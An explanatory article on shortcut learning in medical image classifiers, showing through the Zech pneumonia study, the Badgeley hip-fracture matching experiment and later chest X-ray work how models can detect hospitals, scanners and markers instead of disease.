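# Diagnostic AI that reads the hospital instead of the disease

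## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray or a scan of a tissue slide, and returns a probability that the patient has a certain disease. Developers give it thousands of images labeled diseased or healthy, and the program adjusts itself until its answers agree with the labels. This procedure has produced strong results, but it does not show which parts of the image the answers depend on. Sometimes they depend on something that merely accompanies the disease, such as the hospital, the machine, or a mark that a staff member left on the picture.

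For example, sonographers who find a lump in a breast ultrasound often mark its edges with small crosses, called calipers, to measure it, and the crosses may remain in the saved image. Sonographers have more reason to measure a suspicious lump than normal tissue, so in a collection of these images the crosses help predict cancer. A program that detects the crosses will therefore appear to detect tumours. According to *BUSClean*, which describes open-source software for cleaning these scans, leftover marks can make a model's performance look better or worse than it is.

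### What training optimises

Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a backbone followed by a final prediction layer. The backbone, a long series of layers, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Nobody assigns the features a meaning. One may increase with fluid in the lung, another with the brightness of a corner of the image, and many with mixtures of image properties that have no name.

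Training sets the weights by reducing the loss, a formula whose value grows as the predicted probability of disease, $p$, moves away from the label, $y$. The label is 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for a diseased image and $-\log(1-p)$ for a healthy one, so a diseased image has a loss of 0.11 if the program gives it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if the program gives it 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the prediction layer, the adjustment to $w_j$, the weight of feature $h_j$, is proportional to $(y-p)\,h_j$.

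Nothing in that expression refers to anatomy. A feature's weight goes up if the feature tends to be large in diseased images and small in healthy ones, whether it tracks a tumour or a pair of crosses. The weights in the backbone change in the same way, so the network also gets better at extracting features that help it separate the two groups. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used this standard method in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* to train models whose scores did not always carry over to other hospitals.

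A medical sign and an easier cue will often both predict the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons why networks tend to learn the easier one. Gradient descent favours simple functions, and cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. This is because the factor $(y-p)$ in the formula above shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches $y$, which makes every further adjustment smaller. A larger data set does not solve the problem by itself, since more images from the same hospitals mostly repeat the same associations.

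### The basic terms

A cue is any feature of the input, medical or not, that helps predict the label. The lump and the crosses are both cues. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the available data, but is not a sign of the disease. The crosses are a shortcut only if a model's answers depend on them. Usage in the field is looser. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for the same phenomenon, although a correlation can exist in the data without any model using it.

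Prevalence is the share of people or images in a group that have the disease. Glocker and colleagues studied two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In CheXpert, 41% of the images are labeled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), compared with 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

A confounder is a variable linked both to how the input looks and to how common the disease is. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the study protocol for a system that grades prostate biopsies, gives the scanner as an example. Biopsies from groups of patients with different mixes of cancer grades went through different scanners, so a model could learn to associate the look of a scanner's images with a grade.

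AUC, which some papers write as AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose that crosses appear on 80% of the ultrasound images with cancer and 30% of those without, and that a program checks only for crosses. It ranks a pair correctly when only the cancer image has crosses, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. In another 38% of pairs, both images have crosses or neither does, and guessing gets half of those right. The program therefore reaches an AUC of 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75 without examining any tissue.

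Developers compute such scores on cases they kept out of training. An internal test uses unseen cases from the same sources as the training data, as when a hospital trains a model on most of its patients and tests it on the rest. An external test uses cases from sources not used in training, such as another hospital's archive. External tests are still the exception. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

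### Five kinds of cue

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists a range of documented non-medical cues: the site where a chest X-ray was made, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgical ink on skin, chest drains, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Sorting these cues by origin is useful because a cue's origin largely determines whether it will also be present at the next hospital that uses the model.

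- Site cues tell one hospital or laboratory from another. Each place has its own equipment, image processing and style of marker, and together these leave a site signature. The signature predicts the disease whenever prevalence differs between the places.
- Device cues come from the individual machine. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of a technique that combines light and ultrasound, traces shortcut learning to differences between two instances of a device.
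- Care-process cues reflect how staff delivered care. Staff take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the look of a portable image is a hint that the patient is in a bad way. The urgency of an order carries the same sort of hint, in the records rather than the pixels.
- Traces of treatment or measurement include drains, ink, rulers and calipers. They are there because a clinician had already suspected or found something.
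- Assembly cues arise when researchers put a data set together. If they enrol all the patients first and the healthy volunteers afterwards, a sensor that slowly degrades, or a software update in between, can separate the two groups even though a single machine made every image.

These kinds of shortcut overlap, since a scanner belongs to a site and a drain is also part of the care process. Age, sex and race can serve as shortcuts too, but they are facts about the patient rather than the hospital.

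### Why this is not overfitting

Relying on a shortcut is different from overfitting, an older and better-known failure in which a model fits peculiarities of its individual training images. The standard check for overfitting is to test the model on data held back at random. An overfitted model fails this test because the peculiarities do not recur in the new images, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes because the held-back images contain the same association as the training images.

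Geirhos and colleagues used drawings of stars and moons to show how a model can be right for the wrong reason. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily sorted new drawings with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original drawings, since the moons were smaller. Models using shape, position or pixel count would all score equally well on test drawings that follow the training layout.

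| What the model has learned | Score on training images | Score on new images with the same association | Score once the association is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiarities of single training images (overfitting) | High | Low | Low |
| Position of the object (shortcut) | High | High | Low |
| Shape of the object (intended) | High | High | High |

The remedies for overfitting therefore do little here. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a paper on programs that judge whether a mutation helps to cause cancer, also argues that even a properly trained model can exploit confounders and score well on both training and test data, so the problem is "not one of overfitting".

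An external test is better at exposing a shortcut, but only to the extent that the association between the cue and the disease changes between hospitals. A site signature will seldom predict disease at another hospital. Caliper marks may well do so, because sonographers elsewhere measure lumps too, and a model that relies on the marks could pass. A poor external score is also hard to interpret. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that a drop in performance at another hospital does not identify the cue behind the predictions; the patients there may simply be different, or the images worse.

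### Clever Hans

The problem is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, because he was reacting to small, involuntary changes in that person's posture.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to image classifiers. In a widely used public collection of photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner. The team compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier, and both had excellent test scores. Cutting out the tag clearly weakened the older model's "horse" answer but left the network's answer almost unchanged.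 Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues write that this model had "overfitted" the collection, and the quotation marks are appropriate because the model had passed the held-out test.

### Detectable, associated, used

Both models used the same collection of images, in which the tag went with the label "horse", but only one model depended on the tag.

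Investigators can make three separate claims about a cue. It is detectable if a program can recover it from the image, which they can show by training a classifier to predict the cue. It is associated with the label if it appears more often among the diseased cases or among the healthy ones, which they can show just by counting. A model uses it if changing only the cue would change the output. Showing that a cue is detectable and associated with the label proves that a model could use it, but not that it does.

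A network's features can contain information about a patient's race without the network using it to predict disease. Gichoya and colleagues found that they could predict race from the features of a network built to detect disease in chest X-rays, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues dispute that inference. The test freezes the layers that produce the features, discards the prediction layer and trains a new one to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the features contain information about race. But because the new layer learns its own weights, the test doesn't show how much weight the original layer gave that information.

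Suppose a model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $x_1 + x_2$ as the disease score and $x_1 - x_2$ indicating the patient's sex. Anyone can read both from the same two numbers, yet raising $x_1$ by one and lowering $x_2$ by one changes the reading for sex and leaves the disease score unchanged. Glocker and colleagues regard such models as potentially safe. They would avoid models in which the disease and the characteristic lie along the same direction, because nobody can separate the two. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) adds that success on the same test does not show that the data set is biased either, since some information about a characteristic may be relevant to the diagnosis even in balanced data.

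Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between encoding a patient characteristic and using it in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They passed 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital through six foundation models and measured how well a simple linear classifier could read each of 24 patient characteristics from the features. They then subtracted the part of the features that each characteristic predicts linearly, retrained classifiers for ten X-ray findings, and recorded how far the AUC fell. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by less than 0.001. Race (Black or White) could be read with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the AUC for findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018.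 The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding accounted for about half of the variation in these drops, and predicted them far better than how easily the characteristic could be read.

The subtraction removes only linear traces, and a non-linear classifier could still predict sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. However, when the team tried a non-linear removal method on five characteristics, it ranked them in the same order. Because the classifier was retrained, a small loss in performance may mean that it came to rely on other features, not that the original classifier had ignored sex. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and leaves fluid in the lungs, so a model that depends on it may be using the same signs a radiologist would look for, and that dependence alone does not show that the model is taking a shortcut.

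Phuntsho and colleagues call the two things "cue encoding" and "cue reliance", and name three kinds of evidence that can support a claim of reliance. An investigator can alter the cue directly, for instance by erasing the crosses from an ultrasound image and running the model again. She can break the association between the cue and the diagnosis by using a test set in which crosses appear equally often on images of harmless and cancerous lumps. She can also record the same tissue under different conditions, such as on two machines, and check whether the model's answer changes.

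## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: recognising the hospital

In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that read X-rays still work at hospitals outside their training data, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. For their test, on pneumonia, they gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of providers in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

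The team reproduced CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector, and trained it once on NIH images, once on Mount Sinai images and once on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing, and used the Indiana images only as an external test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

| Training data | Pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set | Mount Sinai alone | NIH alone | Indiana |
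|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The first two models each did worse at the other large hospital than at their own, as one would expect. Oddly, the model trained on both hospitals scored higher on the pooled test set (0.931) than on either the Mount Sinai images (0.805) or the NIH images (0.733), even though the pooled set contained only those images.

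### Why the pooled score was so high

AUC measures how often a model scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. Pooling images from two hospitals creates pairs in which the diseased image comes from one hospital and the healthy image from the other. A model can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

We can use the published figures to calculate how much recognising the hospital helps. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Applying each hospital's overall prevalence gives about 2,872 diseased and 5,516 healthy images from Mount Sinai, and about 266 diseased and 21,796 healthy images from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied a share $a = 0.915$ of the diseased images but only $b = 0.202$ of the healthy ones.

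Now take a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. For a random pair:

- It is right if the diseased image is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which happens in $a(1-b)$ = 73.0% of pairs.
- It has to guess if both images are from the same hospital, which happens in $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ = 25.3% of pairs. Half of the guesses are right.
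- It is wrong in the remaining $(1-a)b$ = 1.7%, where the diseased image is from the NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai.

Adding the first share to half of the second gives

$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\right] = \frac{1 + a - b}{2} \approx 0.857.$$

After external review, Zech and colleagues added such a program to their study, and it scored 0.861. (The small difference presumably arises because prevalence in the test set differed slightly from the overall prevalence.) The program scored higher than the real model did at either hospital, without examining the lungs.

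The same breakdown accounts for the 0.931. Suppose the model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and used the appearance of the lungs only to order the images within each hospital. It would correctly order all of the 73.0% of pairs in which the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, along with 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73.3% of the pairs within the NIH. That comes to 0.929 overall.

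This match is suggestive, but another explanation has to be ruled out. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while the NIH collection probably included many outpatients. A very sick inpatient's lungs may look worse than a healthy outpatient's, in which case a model that uses only the lungs would also order most of the mixed pairs correctly.

A model trained only at Mount Sinai had no way to learn that pneumonia was rarer at the NIH. Yet judging by its pooled score of 0.862, when a diseased Mount Sinai image was paired with a healthy NIH one, it scored the diseased image higher about 90% of the time. For the model trained only at the NIH, the figure is about 80%. To reach 0.931, the model trained on both must have ordered at least 98% of these pairs correctly, even though it was hardly better than the other two at telling diseased from healthy within a hospital.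 Severity can explain much of the pooled score, but probably not the increase that came from training on both hospitals.

The inflation is just as large in measures a clinic would care about. The team set the threshold for each test set so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled set, the model trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the healthy images. It cleared 45% on Mount Sinai images alone and 23% on NIH images alone. With the pooled threshold, a model could also meet the 95% target while missing more than half of the pneumonia cases at the NIH, because 5% of the pooled cases is about 157 and the NIH had only about 266. Pooled scores for mammography models can mislead in the same way.

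### Varying only the prevalence gap

Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in many ways besides prevalence, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall pneumonia prevalence at 5% and equal in men and women. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The table also includes the AUC, calculated with the formula above, for a program that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

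| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Internal test | External test (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. When it was more common at either one, the internal score rose by up to 0.16, but the Indiana score did not improve.

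This is much better evidence that the models used the hospital than the pooled score is, because the researchers changed the association between hospital and pneumonia and the models' behaviour changed with it. The last two rows matter most. In those groups, the hospital with the sicker inpatients had less pneumonia, so general severity should have lowered the internal score if it had any effect, but the score rose. It rose less than in the first two rows, which would make sense if severity and the hospital both raised the score in the first two rows but had opposite effects in the last two.

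The evidence that the gap reduced performance in Indiana is weaker. The external score fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the most extreme case, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap a good deal. The experiment does firmly establish that the internal gains did not carry over to Indiana.

### What gave the hospital away

The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.

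The network recognised the hospital partly from the small metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. These tokens differed between hospitals, and heat maps showed that the network responded strongly to them and to the corners of the image in general.

Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the network could recognise the hospital from many other parts of the image. Its final layers divide an image into a grid of 49 regions, and Zech and colleagues tested how well each region alone identified the hospital in 100 NIH images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The researchers suggest that the network picked up subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images. Radiologists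 would have no reason to notice these differences, and cropping the images would not remove them.

Training a model on one hospital's patients and using it only there may not prevent this problem. Another network distinguished portable images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The system that stored the emergency images kept them with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and they carried distinctive text. The researchers discovered this only when they went through images by hand afterwards.

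Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Because the department was detectable, a model trained only on Mount Sinai data could have used it to predict pneumonia, but the study did not test whether the pneumonia models did. By the formula above, a difference in prevalence of this size would help a model far less than the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

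### The pooled model was still the best in Indiana

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 on the external Indiana data, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the models trained on one. Training on both therefore does not seem to have been a mistake, even though the shortcut inflated the model's internal score.

There are two plausible reasons. The model was trained on more images, from more varied machines and patients. Also, every image in the Indiana test came from the same place, so the Indiana signature probably raised or lowered all the scores by a similar amount, which does not affect the AUC. The prevalence-gap experiment suggests, however, that the model might have done even better if the two hospitals had had similar prevalence.

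None of these external comparisons is precise, because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885 and overlaps those of the other two models. The study found no significant drop in Indiana for either model trained at a single hospital, but with so few cases it could easily have missed a real one.

The hospitals' images were also labelled in different ways. In Indiana, curators read the radiology reports and labelled the images by hand. The NIH used automatic rules. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a language-processing program to label the rest, counting an image as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore reflects a looser definition rather than more disease. The pooled score is still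 misleading, because a model that recognises Mount Sinai can predict more positive labels there whether they come from a looser definition or from more sick patients. But some of the drop between hospitals may come from the models having learned different definitions of pneumonia.

### Later tests on public collections

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, followed up by testing whether adding training data from a second hospital helps. They used four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Spain. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they compared a model trained on one hospital with a model trained on both, testing each on images from both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, the diseased and healthy images from each hospital, and reported the accuracy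 in the worst group instead of AUC.

Adding images from the second hospital to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital. When the team cut the combined training set to the size of the original, the share rose to 51%, so in some of the other cases the benefit had come only from having more images.

The researchers then checked whether the errors matched what they would expect from a model that relies on the hospital. Such a model should become more accurate on diseased images from the high-prevalence hospital and healthy images from the low-prevalence one, and less accurate on the other two groups. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. The evidence is indirect because nobody altered the hospital signature itself, but better use of real medical signs should not reduce accuracy on any group.

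Pneumonia was among the labels whose detection worsened most with the extra data. Detection of an enlarged heart almost always improved, even though its prevalence also differed widely between the hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so the model relies less on identifying the hospital.

This result is compatible with the good Indiana score of the model trained on both hospitals in 2018, because AUC and accuracy at a fixed threshold measure different things. If a model adds the same amount to the score of every image from one hospital, the ranking within that hospital stays the same, and so does the AUC there. But accuracy changes, because more of that hospital's healthy patients score above the threshold.

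*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism at its most extreme in a small demonstration using 433 PadChest images, about half with an enlarged heart and half normal. The cue was the direction of the X-ray beam rather than the hospital. In an AP view the beam enters through the chest, which is usual for patients in bed, and in a PA view it enters through the back. The team chose the training images so that every enlarged heart was in an AP view and every normal image was a PA view, without changing any pixels or labels.

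The model reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern. On test images, its accuracy was 98.2% for those that followed the pattern and 39.6% for those that broke it (enlarged hearts in PA views and normal hearts in AP views).

A model that relied on the view alone would have got almost all of the second group wrong, so this one had probably learned something about hearts as well. The heart is also further from the detector in an AP view and casts a larger shadow, so even a model judging heart size may have mistaken some normal hearts for enlarged ones. The test was also small, with only 53 images that broke the pattern. Zhang and colleagues present it as a motivating example rather than a benchmark, and say that the perfect association does not exist in PadChest as a whole. It shows what a standard network does when a cue predicts the label perfectly, but hospitals produce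 partial associations, and the prevalence-gap experiment is more informative about those.

### Can current models still recognise the hospital?

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of the same four collections an image came from. They used only PA views, so the network could not rely on differences in view. Its overall sensitivity was 0.985, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

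They also trained seven kinds of network to detect disease on each collection and tested them on the others. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR had average AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89 on their own collection but between 0.50 and 0.58 on CheXpert, which is close to guessing. Hospital recognition may not explain the whole drop. On PadChest, two networks trained on the same MIMIC-CXR images scored 0.860 and 0.485, and a difference in hospitals cannot by itself explain that gap, because both networks faced the same change of hospital.

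A network may also recognise a public collection by the resizing and compression its images went through before release, rather than by the hospital they came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove such differences. They converted all four collections to the same file format and image size, cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually are. Their best network still identified the collection with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 99%. When only the heart, the lungs and the large vessels nearby were left in the images, the score was 98.96%.

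Even bare outlines of the organs, drawn as white lines on black, gave about 88%. Dack and Dai suspect that organ shapes may reflect differences in who the patients were. The outlines may also carry traces of the original images, since a segmentation program drew them and may respond differently to each collection's style.

The most useful recent check uses a single collection, so differences between public releases matter less. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran 20,000 X-rays from 79 American sites through 18 public models, most of them foundation models, without retraining them. A linear classifier then predicted each image's origin from the features the models produced. It identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer.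 It identified the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

The second figure is far below the near-perfect recognition of 2018. The task was harder, with 37 institutions instead of three, and the features came from models that nobody had trained to tell hospitals apart. The sites also belonged to just three health systems, and those in the same system may well share equipment and procedures. The contrast between the two figures suggests that much of what seems to identify a hospital may come from its machines. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured only what can be predicted from the features, not what a pneumonia classifier built on them would use.

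## Hip fractures: the scanner and the urgency of the order

A model can also learn shortcuts within a single hospital system, because staff send different patients to different machines and treat some orders as urgent. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues tested whether a hip fracture model relied on such shortcuts in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They gathered 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system in New York. Radiologists had reported a fracture in 779 of them (3%). The researchers also had records of five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 care-process variables, including the scanner, the department, the technician, the date and whether the order was a priority.

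The team trained a separate model to predict each of these variables from the image, and all of them did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. Identifying the scanner was easier than the perfect score suggests, because the team had reduced every variable to two values. The AI only had to tell the two most common scanners apart, not pick one out of 12. An X-ray doesn't directly show how urgent the order was, so the AI presumably inferred the priority from the scanner and the patient's condition.

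The team then predicted fractures from the records, without the image. Patient variables alone gave an AUC of 0.79, about the same as the image. Care-process variables alone gave 0.89, even though they included only what staff knew at the time of the X-ray. Adding the image to the care-process variables did not improve the AUC.

Care-process variables can predict a fracture this well because someone has usually assessed the patient before the X-ray. A person who has fallen and cannot stand is likely to get an urgent X-ray on the emergency department's machine, while a person with a year of hip pain is more likely to get a routine one elsewhere. The cues were therefore associated with fractures, and they were also detectable in the image. To find out whether the fracture model used them, the team had to remove this association from the data.

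### How to build a matched test set

Badgeley and colleagues left the model alone and changed the images they tested it on:

1. They kept all 207 fracture images in the held-out test data.
2. They compared each fracture image with every image without a fracture, using a measure called Gower's distance. For a number such as age, the distance is the difference divided by the range of values in the data. For a category such as the scanner, it is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. The overall distance is the average across the variables.
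3. For each fracture image, they picked the closest image without a fracture and removed it from the pool, so that they could not pick it twice.
4. They ran the model on the selected images and calculated the AUC.

Suppose the fracture patient is 80 and had a priority X-ray on scanner A, and that ages in the data span 80 years. One candidate for comparison is 78 and had a routine X-ray on scanner B. Another is 64 and had a priority X-ray on scanner A. Matching on age alone selects the first, whose distance is 2/80 = 0.025, over the second, whose distance is 16/80 = 0.2. Matching on age, scanner and urgency selects the second, because its distance is 0.2/3 = 0.067 and the first candidate's is (0.025 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.675. The scanner and the urgency can therefore still predict fracture well in a set matched only on age.

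The team built three matched sets, each matched on more variables than the last, and a comparison set of the same size with randomly chosen controls. A preprint with the same title, by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), also gives the error counts.

| How the team chose images without a fracture | AUC | Fractures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
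| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Matched on patient and care-process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

The model flagged about the same number of fractures in each test set, since the fracture images were the same and the team's thresholds barely differed. But false alarms rose from 23% to 63% as the records of the people without fractures became more like those of the fracture patients. On the last set, the model's performance was indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.46 to 0.58.

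Matching on age and sex, the variables that researchers most often have, would have missed the problem completely.

Matching may explain some of the drop by making the task harder. Frail people who have just fallen may have thin or worn bones, and their X-rays may be harder to read than those of randomly chosen patients. But a model that could detect fractures should still have done better than chance, because only one of the matched groups had them.

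The team matched on all the care-process variables together, so the test doesn't show whether the model relied on the scanner, the urgency of the order or a combination of variables. The steps in the table also don't cleanly separate the effects of the patient from those of the hospital, because matching on symptoms happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. Some of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be due to the scanner.

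### The model that failed

The model was much simpler than the phrase "deep learning" suggests. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and ran it through Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They did not retrain the network on X-rays. They compressed the 2,048 features it produced for each image to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most between images. A logistic regression then made the prediction from those ten numbers, and it was the only part trained on the fracture labels.

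This procedure probably discarded much of the evidence of a fracture. A thin break can disappear when the image is shrunk. Each of the 2,048 features is also an average over an 8 × 8 grid, so a strong response at one position is divided by 64. Compressing the features to ten numbers then preserves whatever varies most between images, which in this collection was the scanner. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers.

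The logistic regression therefore had good information about the scanner and probably very little about the bone. It also had only 572 fracture images to learn from, labeled by a program that read the radiologists' notes. The paper acknowledges these limitations and explains that the model was kept simple because the aim was to compare many models rather than train the best one. The experiment is good evidence that this model relied on confounders, but weak evidence about networks that have learned their features from X-rays.

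### The model that passed

The same paper includes a counter-example, a model trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) had reported an AUC of 0.994 for this model. When Badgeley and colleagues, who by then included Gale, applied matching to its test data, the AUC was 0.99 on both the random and fully matched sets.

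| | Mount Sinai model | Adelaide model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | 45,492 |
| Share with a fracture | 3% | About 12% |
| Input | Whole X-ray, 299 × 299 pixels | Neck of the thigh bone only, 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| Image features | Fixed, from everyday photographs | Learned from hip X-rays |
| Labels | Program reading radiologists' notes | Surgical and radiology records, partly checked by a radiologist |
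| AUC after full matching | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Any of these differences could have helped. Cropping removes the edges of the image, where markers usually are, and preserves detail where the bone breaks. Gale and colleagues also tried networks with pre-trained features and shrunken images. These scored only 0.035 lower in AUC than the final model, so shrinking and pre-training are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two hospitals. The severe compression, the small number of fractures and the poorer labels may matter more.

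However, the Adelaide model's matched test was easier. Fewer variables were available for matching, and they were more weakly associated with fracture, possibly because all the test images came from emergency patients. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, who later examined the model in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), had no record of which scanner model produced each image. The matching therefore probably left out the cue that was easiest to detect at Mount Sinai.

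The better argument for the Adelaide model is its AUC of 0.994. At Mount Sinai, patient and care-process variables together predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.87. Such cues were weaker in the Adelaide group, which consisted entirely of emergency patients, so it is hard to see how the model could have reached 0.994 without also detecting the fracture.

The model also ranked X-rays well at Stanford in California, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.980 on 81 hip X-rays. But at the threshold of 0.62 they had chosen in Adelaide, the share of fractures it caught fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which they considered clinically unusable. To catch over 95% at Stanford, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001. A hospital signature that lowered every Stanford score would have this effect, but the audit did not establish the cause.

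### Do weak detectors rely more on easy cues?

A simple calculation helps to explain why one model failed the matched test and the other passed. Suppose an X-ray contains two independent signals, $x_1$ from the bone and $x_2$ from a cue such as the scanner. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and having a fracture raises their averages by $d_1$ and $d_2$. The best possible score is then $d_1x_1 + d_2x_2$, and its AUC is

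$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Matching makes $x_2$ equally high in both groups, but the model still adds it to the score, so it now contributes only noise. The AUC falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_1^2}{\sqrt{2(d_1^2+d_2^2)}}\right).$$

Here are the results for a weak and a strong detector, with a cue that would reach an AUC of 0.75 by itself:

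| AUC from the bone alone | AUC with the cue | AUC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.987 |

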